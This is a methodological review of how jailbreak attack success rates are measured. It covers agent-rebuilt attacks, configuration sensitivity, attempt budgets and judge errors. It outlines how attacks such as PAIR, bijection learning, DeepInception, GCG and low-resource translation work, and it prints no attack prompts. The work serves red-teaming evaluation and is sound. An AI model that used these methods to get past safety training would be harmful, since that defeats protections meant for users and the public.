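The repair step also makes the match less informative. If a rebuilt attack fell more than 10 points short of the published ASR, another agent looked for differences that might explain the shortfall and patched the program. The system kept the patch unless it widened the gap. Six attacks went through this step and five improved. Fang and colleagues report that the mean gap for the six shrank from −16.2 to −7.6 points, although the final gaps for the six attacks marked as repaired average −5.7.

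The system did nothing similar for attacks that overshot. It left SATA-MLM at +20 points, while a result of −20 would have triggered a search for errors. López-Ibáñez and colleagues described this bias in bug-hunting. If the six repaired attacks had kept their original gaps, the mean gap across all thirty would have been about −1.8 points instead of +0.26.

Two of the repaired attacks, SCP and TRIAL, were text-only. TRIAL's first version fell more than 10 points short of its published ASR and its final version finished 2 points above it, so the final match is not clear evidence that the text was sufficient. A reader with only the paper can also adjust the program until the rate looks right, but the published rate then helps determine the program and can no longer serve as an independent check on it.

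Some overshoots suggest that the rebuilt attack is a different procedure. Fang and colleagues attribute SATA-MLM's extra 20 points partly to stronger retries, which reduced invalid generations. The retries may be good engineering, but the auditor is supposed to reject additions that change the attack's behaviour, as these do.

Fang and colleagues' tests of the system's parts raise the same problem. The published ASR for ReNeLLM is 58.9%. The complete system's version scored 72.4%, while the versions built without an auditor and without a planner scored 56% and 58%. Fang and colleagues treat the lower rates as a loss of quality, but both are closer to the published rate. The closer match could be chance, but their interpretation shows that they sometimes treat a high ASR as a sign of fidelity when it may only mean that the attack is stronger.

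They agree that ASR alone can't establish fidelity, and they also did some checks on the programs themselves. For Past-Tense, an attack that rewrites a request up to 20 times, they ran the original and rebuilt programs on three requests. Both succeeded on the same two and used up all 20 attempts on the third. On one of the successful requests, the rebuilt program needed two more rewrites than the original. All 50 QueryAttack prompts they examined had the intended structure, but it is unclear from the description whether those prompts came from the original program or the rebuilt one.

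The most informative check is a manual audit that compares four rebuilt attacks with their official code. It scores each of eight features, including the search budget, the selection rule and unsupported additions, as 0, 1 or 2. All four attacks passed, with totals from 12 to 16 out of 16. Features that didn't apply received full marks, which slightly inflates two attacks' scores. Most deductions were for changed defaults, differences in bookkeeping and extra code that never runs under normal settings.

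This is good evidence that the agents can preserve a method's main steps when they have its code. It also shows that the audit score and the ASR are only loosely connected. ReNeLLM passed with 13 points despite an ASR 13.5 points too high. TrojFill scored 15, but its ASR was 9.5 points too low. Fang and colleagues attribute this shortfall to how the program interacts with the models at run time. In backup slides for their conference talk, they describe all these checks as targeted and "not an exhaustive trace proof".

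All six attacks in these checks had official code. The audit couldn't have covered the eight text-only attacks, because they had no original code to compare against. For those eight, the ASR is the main evidence that the agents implemented the attacks correctly.

### When the text was enough

For a short attack, a paper that prints the prompts in full often seems to be enough to reproduce roughly the published ASR. All eight text-only attacks finished within 12 points of their published rates. In the test with and without code, four of the five text-only versions were closer to the published rate than the versions built with code.

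The text-only version of GTA fell about 49 points short, which supports a more pessimistic view. SATA-MLM's fell about 15 points short, which supports it less strongly. Both views could be right if how much a reader has to guess depends on the amount of scaffolding, but five attacks are too few to establish that.

"Text" here includes the appendices. The planner's instructions tell it to treat a missing prompt as a defect and to search the appendices for the exact wording. The optimistic view therefore applies to papers that print their prompts. It may not hold for a reader who has only the methods section, or a paper published without its prompts.

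The study provides much less evidence about searches. Five of the eight text-only attacks are single-pass, and only two, MAJIC and TRIAL, have the target in the loop. MAJIC fell 8.5 points short, and TRIAL needed the repair step. AutoDAN, the genetic search that Nguyen and colleagues ran, isn't among the thirty, and Fang and colleagues leave attacks that need access to a model's internals to future work. The study therefore doesn't show whether "mutate and select" papers contain enough detail for others to replicate their attacks.

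### Running all thirty attacks under the same conditions

Rebuilding the attacks let Fang and colleagues test them all on ten models with the same requests and the same judge. They found that a model's average ASR can hide large differences between attacks. GPT-5.1 had a mean ASR of 29.5%, but the rates for individual attacks ranged from 0% to 94%.

These results depend on how well the attacks were rebuilt. DeepInception, TAP and AIM all scored 0% against GPT-5.1. The model probably resists DeepInception, since the rebuilt program earned full marks in the manual audit. AIM's score is harder to interpret because the agents built the attack from text alone. The program works, since it reached 88% against GPT-4, but a formatting difference from the original that hardly mattered against an older model might matter more against a newer one.

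Comparisons between types of attack need similar care. Against GPT-5.1, the sampling attacks averaged 50.9% and the attacks that use feedback from the target averaged 26.8%, the reverse of the order against GPT-4. Fang and colleagues suggest that the value of feedback depends on how informative a target's refusals are. But the sampling group has only five attacks, and two are variants of one method, JAIL-CON, that scored 94% and 90%. The other three average 23.5%, below the average for attacks that use feedback.

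### Other tests of agents that implement papers

Researchers have also built benchmarks that test AI agents on papers outside jailbreaking. *NatureBench* (2026) describes several, which differ in how much of the method they give the agent. AutoExperiment provides a paper's code with progressively larger parts hidden. In PaperBench (Starace et al., 2025), agents must rebuild machine-learning papers from scratch. In FIRE-Bench, they get only a broad research question and must rediscover a known finding.

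AutoExperiment's approach would work well for jailbreak attacks. Jailbreak Foundry compares having all of the code with having none, so it can't separate the effect of a missing default from that of a missing retry. Hiding one kind of detail at a time would show which omissions hurt replication most.

PaperBench has a different advantage, because it grades agents with rubrics that draw on input from the papers' authors. A rubric can give credit for a correct selection step even if the final number is off, and can catch a program that gets the right number by the wrong method. In Jailbreak Foundry, only the manual audit of four attacks is comparable. *RECLAIM* (2026) makes a paper's claims the target of reproduction. For a jailbreak paper, that could mean checking whether one attack still beats another, even if neither reaches its published ASR.

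Agents that can rebuild jailbreak attacks may not be able to rebuild other kinds of papers. Fang and colleagues say that general-purpose agents often fail to produce jailbreak code that both runs and matches the original results. They credit their own success largely to the shared framework, which works because jailbreak attacks have much in common. A paper that trains a new model from scratch would require the agents to build far more.

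*PixJail* (2026) applies a similar method to attacks on image generators. Its agents rebuilt eleven attacks, some without official code, and the results differed from the published ones by 2.1% on average, with a median of 0%. If these are absolute differences, at least half of the results matched exactly or did so after rounding. Such close agreement would be surprising for image generators, whose output varies randomly, unless many of the success rates were near 0% or 100%.

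PixJail also keeps a memory of earlier papers, reusable templates and past failures, which it uses when rebuilding the next attack. Jailbreak Foundry's coder, by contrast, is instructed never to look at existing attacks in the framework. PixJail works more like an experienced researcher, who fills gaps in a paper with what similar papers usually do. This may produce better programs, but the result is a weaker test of the paper because some of the missing details may have come from other people's work.

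## One named attack, many configurations

Fang and colleagues benchmarked each rebuilt attack in its "paper-matched configuration". A configuration is one choice of values for all of an attack's settings, and most attacks can run in many configurations. Two researchers who report results for the same named attack may therefore have run different procedures.

In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, published in May 2026, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal measured how much an attack's success rate (ASR) depends on its configuration. They ran one well-known attack in nine configurations and another in 36. On one target, the second attack's best configuration had an ASR of 81%, while the average across all 36 was about 16%.

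### Two attacks and their settings

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), which uses one language model to attack another. The attacking model writes a candidate prompt, the target responds, and a judge scores the response. After a failure, the attacking model receives the response and the score and writes a new candidate. Its instructions come from one of three templates, each built around a different style of persuasion.

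A stream is a series of rounds that share one conversation history, and its depth is the maximum number of rounds it may run. Chao and colleagues normally use 30 streams of up to three rounds, spread the three templates across the streams, and stop at the first success. Maple and colleagues used a single stream and paired each template with each of three depths, which gives nine configurations.

Huang, Li and Tang (2024) introduced bijection learning in *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*. The attack teaches the target an encoding through examples in the prompt, then sends the request in that encoding. The program draws the encoding at random, so it can always try again with a new one. Maple and colleagues varied how much of the alphabet the encoding changes and how many translation examples the target sees. Six values for each setting give 36 configurations.

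Both attacks were tested on the same 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public dataset. All the targets were small open models.

### Best, mean and union

Maple and colleagues propose two measures to accompany the best ASR. Variant sensitivity is the gap between the best and the mean ASR, as a share of the best. If $A_c$ is the ASR of configuration $c$ and $\bar{A}$ is the mean over all tested configurations,

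$$\text{variant sensitivity} = \frac{\max_c A_c - \bar{A}}{\max_c A_c}.$$

It is 0 when every configuration does equally well, and it approaches 1 when one configuration works and a great many others fail. Union coverage is the share of requests that at least one configuration breaks:

$$\text{union coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\exists\, c : s_{ic} = 1\right],$$

where $s_{ic}$ is 1 if configuration $c$ succeeds on request $i$. This is the any-attempt rule applied across configurations.

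On Mistral-7B, PAIR's best configuration succeeded on 69 of the 100 requests, and the nine configurations averaged 39.7%. The sensitivity is $(69 - 39.7)/69 = 0.425$, so the average success rate was 42.5% below the best. PAIR succeeded on 88 of the requests under at least one configuration, including 19 on which the best configuration failed. Similarly, on Qwen3-0.6B, PAIR succeeded on 75% of requests under its best configuration and on 93% under at least one.

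Bijection learning varied much more. The means and sensitivities for Qwen3 and Llama in this table are calculated from the full grids of results:

| Attack and target | Best ASR | Mean ASR | Sensitivity | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.425 | 88% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
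| Bijection learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

A single setting can account for much of the variation. On Mistral-7B, with the alphabet setting fixed at its most successful value, changing only the number of translation examples varied the ASR from 49% to 81%.

The encoding may contribute little to bijection learning's best configurations. On all three targets, most successes came at one end of the alphabet setting, which appears to count the letters that the encoding leaves unchanged. If so, all 26 letters are unchanged at that end, and the target receives the request in plain English. Maple and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but it fits Huang and colleagues' finding that weaker models fail to learn encodings that change many letters. If the conclusion is right, the 81% on Mistral-7B shows how the model responds to an ordinary request after some translation examples.

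Nguyen and colleagues recommend a baseline that tests unmodified requests with the same generation settings and response budget as the attack. Comparing the two would show how much the encoding adds.

### Baselines without configurations

Suppose a new attack reaches 60% on Mistral-7B with the same 100 requests. It beats the average PAIR configuration by 20 points and loses to the best one by 9. If the paper reports only that the attack "outperforms PAIR", a reader can't tell whether that holds for other PAIR configurations.

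Researchers do run PAIR in different forms. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, used it as a baseline, as did Huang and colleagues, and it is also a baseline in *JailbreakSkill* (2026). None of these matches the original setup:

| Source | Attacking model | Most target responses per request |
|---|---|---|
| Chao and colleagues | Mixtral 8x7B | 90, in 30 streams of 3 rounds |
| Huang and colleagues | Not stated | 6 to 47, depending on the target and the request set |
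| He and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 100 |
| *JailbreakSkill* | Qwen2.5-7B | 30, over up to 30 rounds |

These differences can change the result substantially. When Chao and colleagues tried three attacking models against the same target, Vicuna-13B, the ASR was 88% with Mixtral, 78% with Vicuna itself and 69% with GPT-3.5. In another test, removing the examples from the attacking model's instructions cut the ASR from 93% to 76%. The default version's ASR was 88% in the first test and 93% in the second, although both used Mixtral to attack Vicuna.

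Published rates for PAIR against GPT-4o on HarmBench are even further apart, at 25% in Huang and colleagues' study and 78.5% in He and colleagues'. A new attack that scored 50% would beat PAIR only if compared with the first figure. The two studies also used different judges and selections of HarmBench requests, and perhaps different versions of GPT-4o, so it's unclear from the rates alone how much of the gap comes from the configuration.

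Huang and colleagues specify PAIR's budget only as a total, 40 responses per request in that test. A program could use all 40 in one long conversation or divide them among many short ones. The division could affect the ASR, because Chao and colleagues found that successes were most likely in the first two rounds, with diminishing returns after that.

For bijection learning, by contrast, Huang and colleagues chose the type of encoding, the number of letters it changes and the budget separately for each target. Their new attack beat PAIR by 34 points on GPT-4o. It may well be the stronger attack, but they report adjusting only the budget for PAIR, so some of the margin may come from the extra tuning.

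The original paper may not be much help to a replicator who has to guess a missing setting. Chao and colleagues found one PAIR template typically the least effective, but it performed best in Maple and colleagues' tests. A replicator who relied on the original ranking could have used a weak baseline while believing it was strong.

Fang and colleagues' paper-matched configurations remove some of this guesswork. But each attack keeps the budget and tuning from its original paper, so those choices partly determine how the attacks rank.

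### The choice of grid

The mean, and therefore the sensitivity, depends on which configurations the authors include. For bijection learning on Qwen3-0.6B, 24 of the 36 configurations never succeeded. Leaving them out changes the sensitivity considerably:

| Configurations included | Best ASR | Mean ASR | Sensitivity | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 36 | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| The 12 that succeeded at least once | 52% | 21.3% | 0.59 | 85% |
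| The 6 strongest | 52% | 39.5% | 0.24 | 83% |

All three rows describe the same attack on the same target. Authors could arrive at the last row without trying to make their method look better, since they often discard settings that fail in a pilot test before the main experiment. Discarding those settings hardly changes the union, because a configuration that never succeeds adds nothing to it.

The number of configurations also limits the sensitivity. A grid with $m$ configurations reaches its maximum sensitivity, $1 - 1/m$, when one configuration works and all the others fail completely. This maximum is 0.89 for PAIR's nine configurations and 0.97 for bijection learning's 36, so the two attacks' sensitivities are not quite on the same scale.

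Maple and colleagues say that authors needn't test every possible configuration but should report the ones they did test, which are often several already. This is a good answer to the objection about the cost of testing a large grid, but it leaves each author free to choose the grid.

That freedom weakens their claim that the measure makes attacks easier to compare. In their example, one attack has a best ASR of 80% and a sensitivity of 0.8, while another has a best ASR of 50% and a sensitivity of 0.2. The mean ASRs are 16% and 40%, so the attack with the lower best ASR does better on average. But if the first grid includes many settings that nobody would use and the second doesn't, the reversal is due more to the choice of grids than to the attacks.

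Chouldechova and colleagues call a comparison of two ASRs conceptually coherent when the quantities they estimate can be meaningfully compared. They want researchers to define those quantities first, including the attacker's resources and constraints. The mean ASR over a grid of configurations estimates how well an attacker would do by picking one at random. An attacker who could test configurations beforehand would drop the ones that fail, so the mean would underestimate that attacker's success.

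### Extra attempts

Union coverage gives the attack more attempts than any single configuration has, and that alone tends to raise the success rate. A request for which only one of the 36 configurations works counts the same as one for which all 36 work.

Maple and colleagues argue that the best ASR correctly describes the strongest configuration but misses requests on which only other configurations succeed. Those requests matter to a developer whose attackers can switch between configurations. This is their response to the objection that the best ASR is the right figure to report because it represents what an attacker can do.

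This answers the objection, but it doesn't establish that the configurations complement each other. Repeated runs of a single configuration can also succeed on different requests, because the attacking model's prompts and the random encodings vary from run to run. In Huang and colleagues' tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a single encoding succeeded on 46.7% of requests on average, while trying up to 20 encodings per request raised the rate to 86.3%.

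Configurations of PAIR that differ only in depth are especially unlikely to complement each other. Depth limits the number of rounds, so a longer search starts with the same steps as a shorter one. If both stop at the first success, and the shorter search succeeds on a request where the longer one fails, the most likely explanation is chance. Taking the union of their successes would treat that request as evidence that the configurations differ.

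A fairer test would run the best configuration as many times as there are configurations in the grid and compare the result with the union. Maple and colleagues used one PAIR stream to separate the effects of template and depth from those of repeated sampling. That works for each configuration's own ASR, but the union of nine runs still includes the effect of repeated sampling.

The original PAIR results suggest that combining templates may help less when each template gets more attempts. Chao and colleagues ran three templates together across 30 streams, so their headline rate already counts a success by any of the three. They report 88 successes on Vicuna, and the best template found 82 of these when tested individually. The other templates therefore added only 6 points, whereas combining templates added 19 points over the best one in Maple and colleagues' single-stream test on Mistral-7B.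 The two tests used different target models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

One remedy is to report the number of attempts with the success rate. When an attack consists of $K$ fixed templates, He and colleagues try each one once and report the result as ASR@K. CodeAttack, for example, scored 62% on Llama-3.1-8B with a single template and 95.5% with up to eight attempts, one for each of its templates.

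Maple and colleagues reply more convincingly to the objection that readers can already get this information from existing papers. Some papers report ASRs for several configurations, but they seldom report which requests each one broke, and nobody can calculate the union without that. In Maple and colleagues' results for bijection learning on Llama-3.1-8B, the union was 43%, but the 36 ASRs have a maximum of 17% and add up to 97%, so a reader with only those figures could conclude only that the union was between 17% and 97%.

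### Judge errors

If a judge sometimes passes failed responses, running an attack in more configurations gives it more chances to make that mistake. With 100 requests and 36 configurations, one such mistake raises the mean ASR by about 0.03 percentage points but can raise the union ASR by 1 point.

Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority verdict of three experts on 100 responses. The judge they chose, Llama Guard, labelled 7% of the responses that the experts considered failures as successful jailbreaks. If errors at that rate were independent, a request that resisted every configuration would have a 48% chance of counting as broken after nine failed responses, and a 93% chance after 36. Real errors probably inflate the count less, because a judge is likely to repeat its mistakes and a plain refusal is easy to recognise. Judges also miss real successes, and taking the union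 of results across configurations gives them more chances to detect one.

Huang and colleagues provide more direct evidence, since they had people check the responses an automated judge had marked unsafe. The human check lowered the ASR from 82.2% to 64.1% for GPT-4o-mini, with up to 36 attempts per request, but only from 89.6% to 86.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with up to 20. The two tests differ in more than the number of attempts, but an 18-point drop is about as large as the gap between best and union for either attack on Mistral-7B.

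Maple and colleagues don't address judge errors in their replies to objections, so one of their results needs checking. On Mistral-7B, some weaker configurations of bijection learning had success rates of 17% to 28% with a single translation example but almost never succeeded with two or more. They take this to mean that some requests are vulnerable only under particular combinations of settings. The pattern is odd, though, because more examples should make an encoding easier to learn. The six strongest configurations together broke 95% of requests, and the weaker ones brought the combined success rate to 100%. Someone would have to read the responses to those last five requests to find out whether the attack really broke them.

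## Attempt budgets, stopping rules and judges

Every search attack needs a limit on its attempts and a judge to decide when one has worked. Nguyen and colleagues measured how much these choices affect attack success rate (ASR), using eight attacks, three small open models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B) and 50 requests from AdvBench. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts turned one attack's 32-point lead over another into a 50-point deficit. Changing the judge lowered a third attack's ASR from 96% to 2.7%.

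### Repeated attempts

If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability $p$, then $K$ independent attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^K$, so at least one succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. With $p = 0.01$, that probability is about 60% after 90 attempts, PAIR's original budget, and about 98% after 400. Each attempt still has only a 1% chance of success, but a reader who sees only "60%" could easily take the attack for a strong method.

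The formula assumes that attempts don't affect each other and that $p$ stays the same. An attack that rewrites its prompt after each refusal breaks both assumptions, because each response shapes the next prompt. Later attempts may then succeed more often than earlier ones, or less often, as PAIR's did after the second round.

The formula also applies to only one request at a time. Requests differ in difficulty, so putting their average $p$ into the formula gives the wrong ASR for the whole set. If half the requests have $p = 0.02$ and the other half never succeed, the average is still 0.01, but the ASR after 90 attempts is 42%.

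*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) handles this by treating $p$ as unknown and describing it with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves over the values from 0 to 1. With parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the expected success rate after $K$ attempts is

$$\text{ASR}(K) = 1 - \frac{B(\alpha,\, \beta + K)}{B(\alpha,\, \beta)},$$

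where $B$ is the beta function. If $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 9.9$, the average $p$ is again 0.01, but most requests have a $p$ very close to zero, and the ASR after 90 attempts is only 21%.

Even this curve was too smooth to fit the data in *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), where some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt and many never succeeded in 100. The paper therefore adds a separate group of requests whose $p$ is exactly zero. The ASR at one budget isn't enough to calculate the ASR at another, because the result also depends on how difficulty varies across the requests.

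### A reversed ranking

Nguyen and colleagues compared DeepInception, which places the request inside a layered science-fiction story, with the rewriting attack, in which the target rephrases the request over several rounds. They ran both attacks against Vicuna and used Qwen3-30B as the judge, applying the StrongREJECT criteria.

| | DeepInception | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Original setup | 32%, with one response | 64%, with five streams of up to five rounds |
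| Changed setup | 66%, with five responses | 16%, with one stream of up to five rounds |

The changed setup allowed each attack at most five target responses per request. Rewriting led by 32 points before the change, and DeepInception led by 50 points after it.

The repeated-attempt formula gives a rough estimate of how much retrying raised the success rates. If DeepInception had a 32% chance of success on every request, five independent attempts would succeed on 85% of them. The observed 66% is lower, as one would expect if some requests are much harder than others. For rewriting, five independent streams that each succeeded on 16% of requests would together succeed on 58%, close to the original 64%, so much of that attack's apparent strength may have come from starting five times.

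This is only a guess, because dropping four streams from the rewriting attack removed four starting points as well as up to 20 responses. Running five streams for one round each would have kept the limit at five responses and shown how much the starting points matter. It is also unclear whether the judge in the changed setup scored every revision in the remaining stream or only the last one. Equal limits on target responses don't equalise the total work, since rewriting makes extra calls to rephrase prompts and check for refusals.

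Nguyen and colleagues do not claim statistical significance. Gaps this large are hard to attribute to the choice of 50 requests alone, but they ran the full experiment only once, so nobody knows how much the results of a second run would differ.

### Eight attacks and three judges

The judges had an even larger effect. Each attack in the main experiment faced 150 cases, 50 requests on each of three targets, and these are the numbers of successes, added up from the published rates:

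| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | StrongREJECT criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 144 | 94 | 4 |
| PAIR | 137 | 69 | 31 |
| Rewriting | 132 | 23 | 34 |
| DeepInception | 99 | 0 | 56 |
| GCG | 99 | 32 | 40 |
| AutoDAN | 95 | 10 | 55 |
| Persuasive prompts | 93 | 10 | 79 |
| In-context examples | 21 | 2 | 23 |

The low-resource language attack translates the request into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, then translates the answers back into English. It ranked first under the keyword rule and last under the StrongREJECT criteria. When Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final responses from Vicuna, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The keyword rule counts these responses as successes, although they give the attacker nothing.

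The judges can rank attacks in opposite orders, so they differ in more than strictness. The classifier passed 94 of the translation attack's cases and none of DeepInception's, while the StrongREJECT judge passed 4 of the translation cases and 56 of the DeepInception cases. The keyword rule can also be stricter than the StrongREJECT judge. With persuasive prompts against Vicuna, the keyword rule passed 46 requests and the StrongREJECT judge passed all 50. On at least four requests, every response contained a listed refusal phrase, but the StrongREJECT judge still counted at least one response as a success. This would happen if a compliant answer came with a disclaimer that used one of those phrases.

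These counts can't show which judge was right, because nobody labelled the responses independently. Nobody had validated Qwen3-30B for this task either. Its scores were close to all-or-nothing. For persuasive prompts against Vicuna, the mean score was exactly 1, the maximum, and for most other attacks the mean almost equalled the share of requests that passed. The written criteria call for the higher score in cases of doubt, which may partly explain this.

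### Where the StrongREJECT criteria came from

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, designed the criteria because many jailbreak papers reported success rates near 100% for attacks that seemed to produce little useful output. One example was a translation attack with a claimed 43% success rate against GPT-4. When they tried to reproduce it with Scots Gaelic, the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

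"A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks" tested its judge on 1,361 responses to 17 attacks. Five people rated each response, and the median rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was the reference. Keyword matching scored responses 0.48 too high on average. It also tended to rank attacks in the wrong order, with a rank correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The StrongREJECT criteria, applied by GPT-4o-mini, scored responses 0.01 too high on average and had a rank correlation of 0.85.

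Souly and colleagues explain the gap by distinguishing a target's willingness to answer from its ability to answer well. They ran 37 attacks on Dolphin, a model with its safety training removed. The attacks that best overcame refusals in other models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. A judge that checks only for refusals can detect increased willingness but not this drop in quality.

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* says that researchers can use its criteria with any language model. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the original validation doesn't carry over when another model applies the criteria. The written criteria also matter, apart from the choice of model. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* compared six judging methods, most of them run on the same underlying model, and still found substantial differences in their agreement with people, with StrongREJECT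 among the best.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives a reason to doubt judges' scores. Its researchers attacked four models and collected 6,642 responses that a trained version of the StrongREJECT judge had scored above 0.5. Human labellers considered only 1,437 (22%) of them harmful. (The paper reports that 78% were harmful, but its counts show that 78% were not.) Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced sample of these responses.

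Every response in this sample had already passed one judge, so the easy cases, such as plain refusals, were mostly gone. The result therefore doesn't show that judges do no better than chance in general. A search that continues until a judge passes a response produces the same kind of sample, so this result is the better guide to how the judge performs on responses selected by a long search. Souly and colleagues' result is the better guide to how it performs on ordinary responses.

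### One hundred identical requests

Nguyen and colleagues also sent Llama 2 each of the 50 requests 100 times without any attack. The success rate had been 0% under all three judges with a single response per request. With 100 responses per request, it was 100% under keyword matching, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the StrongREJECT criteria. The temperature was 0.8, the default in the software they used to run the model.

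Some responses were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request. One researcher read responses and estimated, without formal criteria, that about 42% of requests had at least one real success.

That estimate matters because a small error rate could explain the whole result. If a judge wrongly marked 0.7% of failed responses as successes, and its errors were independent, the ASR would reach 50% after 100 responses even if the target never gave a harmful answer. The manual reading was informal, but it suggests that most of the successes were real.

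Nguyen and colleagues hypothesize that safety training may make harmful answers unlikely without ruling them out, so one refusal is weak evidence of how a model will respond to repeated requests. The experiment also shows why they want a baseline to have the same budget as the attack, since a baseline of one unmodified request would have made almost any attack on Llama 2 look effective.

### What the record leaves out

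Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the thesis their paper draws on doesn't fully specify which responses each judge received. They report that all three judges used the same set of responses, but in different ways. The keyword rule passed a request if any response lacked a refusal phrase. A separate scorer chose one response for the classifier. Qwen3-30B scored every response and kept the highest score.

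Part of the difference between the keyword rule and the classifier could therefore come from how many responses each judged. The drop from 144 successes to 4 is harder to explain this way because, according to that account, Qwen3-30B had as many chances to find a success as the keyword rule did.

The thesis also omits a step from the StrongREJECT formula, which should convert ratings of 1 to 5 into scores from 0 to 1. Without the conversion, any response that isn't a refusal scores at least 1 and passes the 0.5 threshold, so a replicator who followed the thesis would build a much more lenient judge. Nguyen and colleagues say that someone still needs to check the code, but the published averages suggest that it includes the conversion. With the conversion, every score is a multiple of one eighth, and each average multiplied by 50 requests is a whole number of eighths.

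The description of the repeated-request experiment has a similar gap. The paper lists a fixed random seed of 0 and says the settings stayed the same. The same prompt and seed would normally produce the same answer each time, so the seed probably changed between the 100 calls, but the paper doesn't say how.

### When two success rates can be compared

DeepInception had a single response and rewriting had five streams, so the first ranking hardly compared the two attacks fairly. Chouldechova and colleagues explain more generally when such comparisons make sense. They treat an ASR as an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds on a request drawn from some population. To define that probability, researchers have to state what counts as success, which population the requests represent, and what the attacker can do, including how many attempts are allowed.

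Comparing two attack success rates (ASRs) requires conceptual coherence, meaning that the probabilities they estimate are worth comparing, and measurement validity, meaning that each ASR estimates its own probability accurately. Testing more requests reduces random error but can't guarantee either condition.

Their main example of incoherence is a published comparison between two attacks on Llama 2 13B. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) appends a string of text to the request and improves the string over many steps. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and samples answers under many decoding settings, which control how the model picks its words. Generation Exploitation's developers reported an ASR of 89% for their method and 31% for GCG.

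*Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* compares its own attack with GCG but gives the two different numbers of attempts. It runs GCG for 500 steps and samples one response to the final prompt. For its own attack, it samples eight responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and submits the most promising one to the judge. If each response to a request has a 1% chance of success, 392 responses have a 98% chance of including at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a more even comparison would have tested 392 of the 500 strings that GCG produced during its run.

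They also reran Generation Exploitation with 49 responses per request under each setting. For most settings, the success rate of a single response stayed near 20%, but the rate of at least one success in 49 rose with the temperature. Differences in how $p$ is spread across requests account for this. Suppose that at a low temperature, one request in five always succeeds and the rest never do. The ASR then stays at 20% however many attempts are made. If a higher temperature gives every request a 20% chance, a single response still succeeds 20% of the time, but almost every request succeeds at least once in 49 attempts.

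In a third case, an evaluation of 17 attacks allowed each attack about 50 attempts per request but gave the unmodified requests only one. On Llama 2 7B, the best attack had a success rate of 88%, most of the others were below 60%, and the unmodified requests were at 31%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each unmodified request at a temperature of 2.0, the success rate for those requests rose to 83%.

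The 83% needs some caution because it was scored by the classifier released with Generation Exploitation, not the judge used in the original evaluation. Nguyen and colleagues took their classifier from the same project, and in the test with 100 identical requests it reported 80% where the manual estimate was 42%. Text sampled at a temperature of 2.0 is also more likely to be incoherent. The true baseline could be well below 83%, although the argument for giving it as many attempts as the attacks would still hold.

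### Valid measurement

Chouldechova and colleagues set judge errors aside in those examples and take them up separately. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate of single responses. If a judge passes a share TPR of the real successes and a share FPR of the failures, the ASR it reports will on average be

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

In their example, two targets each have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. On the first target, it labels 76% of successful attempts and 16% of failed ones as successful, so the measured rate is 46%. On the second, it labels 90% and 30% as successful, so the measured rate is 60%. The second target looks less safe only because the judge makes different errors on it.

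A judge's error rate can also differ between attacks. An attack that confuses the target with strings of nonsense may get more rambling answers, which some judges tend to count as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a study in which the choice of judge changed which of two targets looked more vulnerable. With a rule-based judge, an attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but with a ChatGPT judge it was 64% and 36%.

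The requests can also be invalid. In the evaluation of 17 attacks, ten requests supposedly violated OpenAI's policy on political activities, and the reported ASR for that category exceeded 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests with the policy and found that answering would clearly violate it in one case, be borderline in seven and be clearly acceptable in two. Many of the requests asked whether the model could do something, so a harmless "yes" could count as a successful attack.

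### Two jobs for a judge

A judge can end a search, measure its result, or both. Generation Exploitation used separate models for two similar tasks, selecting the most promising response and judging it. Its developers trained both models in the same way on different samples of the same kind of data, so they may make the same mistakes. When Chouldechova and colleagues also used the final judge for selection, the attack success rate rose only modestly.

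A judge's errors do more damage when the judge also stops the search. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of real success, the budget is 90 attempts, and the search stops at the first response the judge passes. The error-prone judge in this table never misses a success but passes 1% of failures.

| Judge that ends the search | Judge that measures the result | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | 60% |
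| Error-prone | The same error-prone judge | 84% |
| Error-prone | Accurate | 42% |

With the error-prone judge in both roles, the search reports success on 84% of requests, but about half of those successes are false. An accurate final judge removes the false ones and leaves 42%. That is still below 60%, because some searches stopped at a false success before reaching an attempt that would have worked.

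Researchers differ on whether the judge that guides the search should also score the final responses. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) uses GPT-4o in both roles, for its own attack and for every rival, so that no method benefits from a different judge. But methods that search harder against the judge have more chances to find its mistakes. The program also saves each verdict and reuses it if the same response recurs, so a response that scored high by chance during the search keeps that score in the final evaluation.

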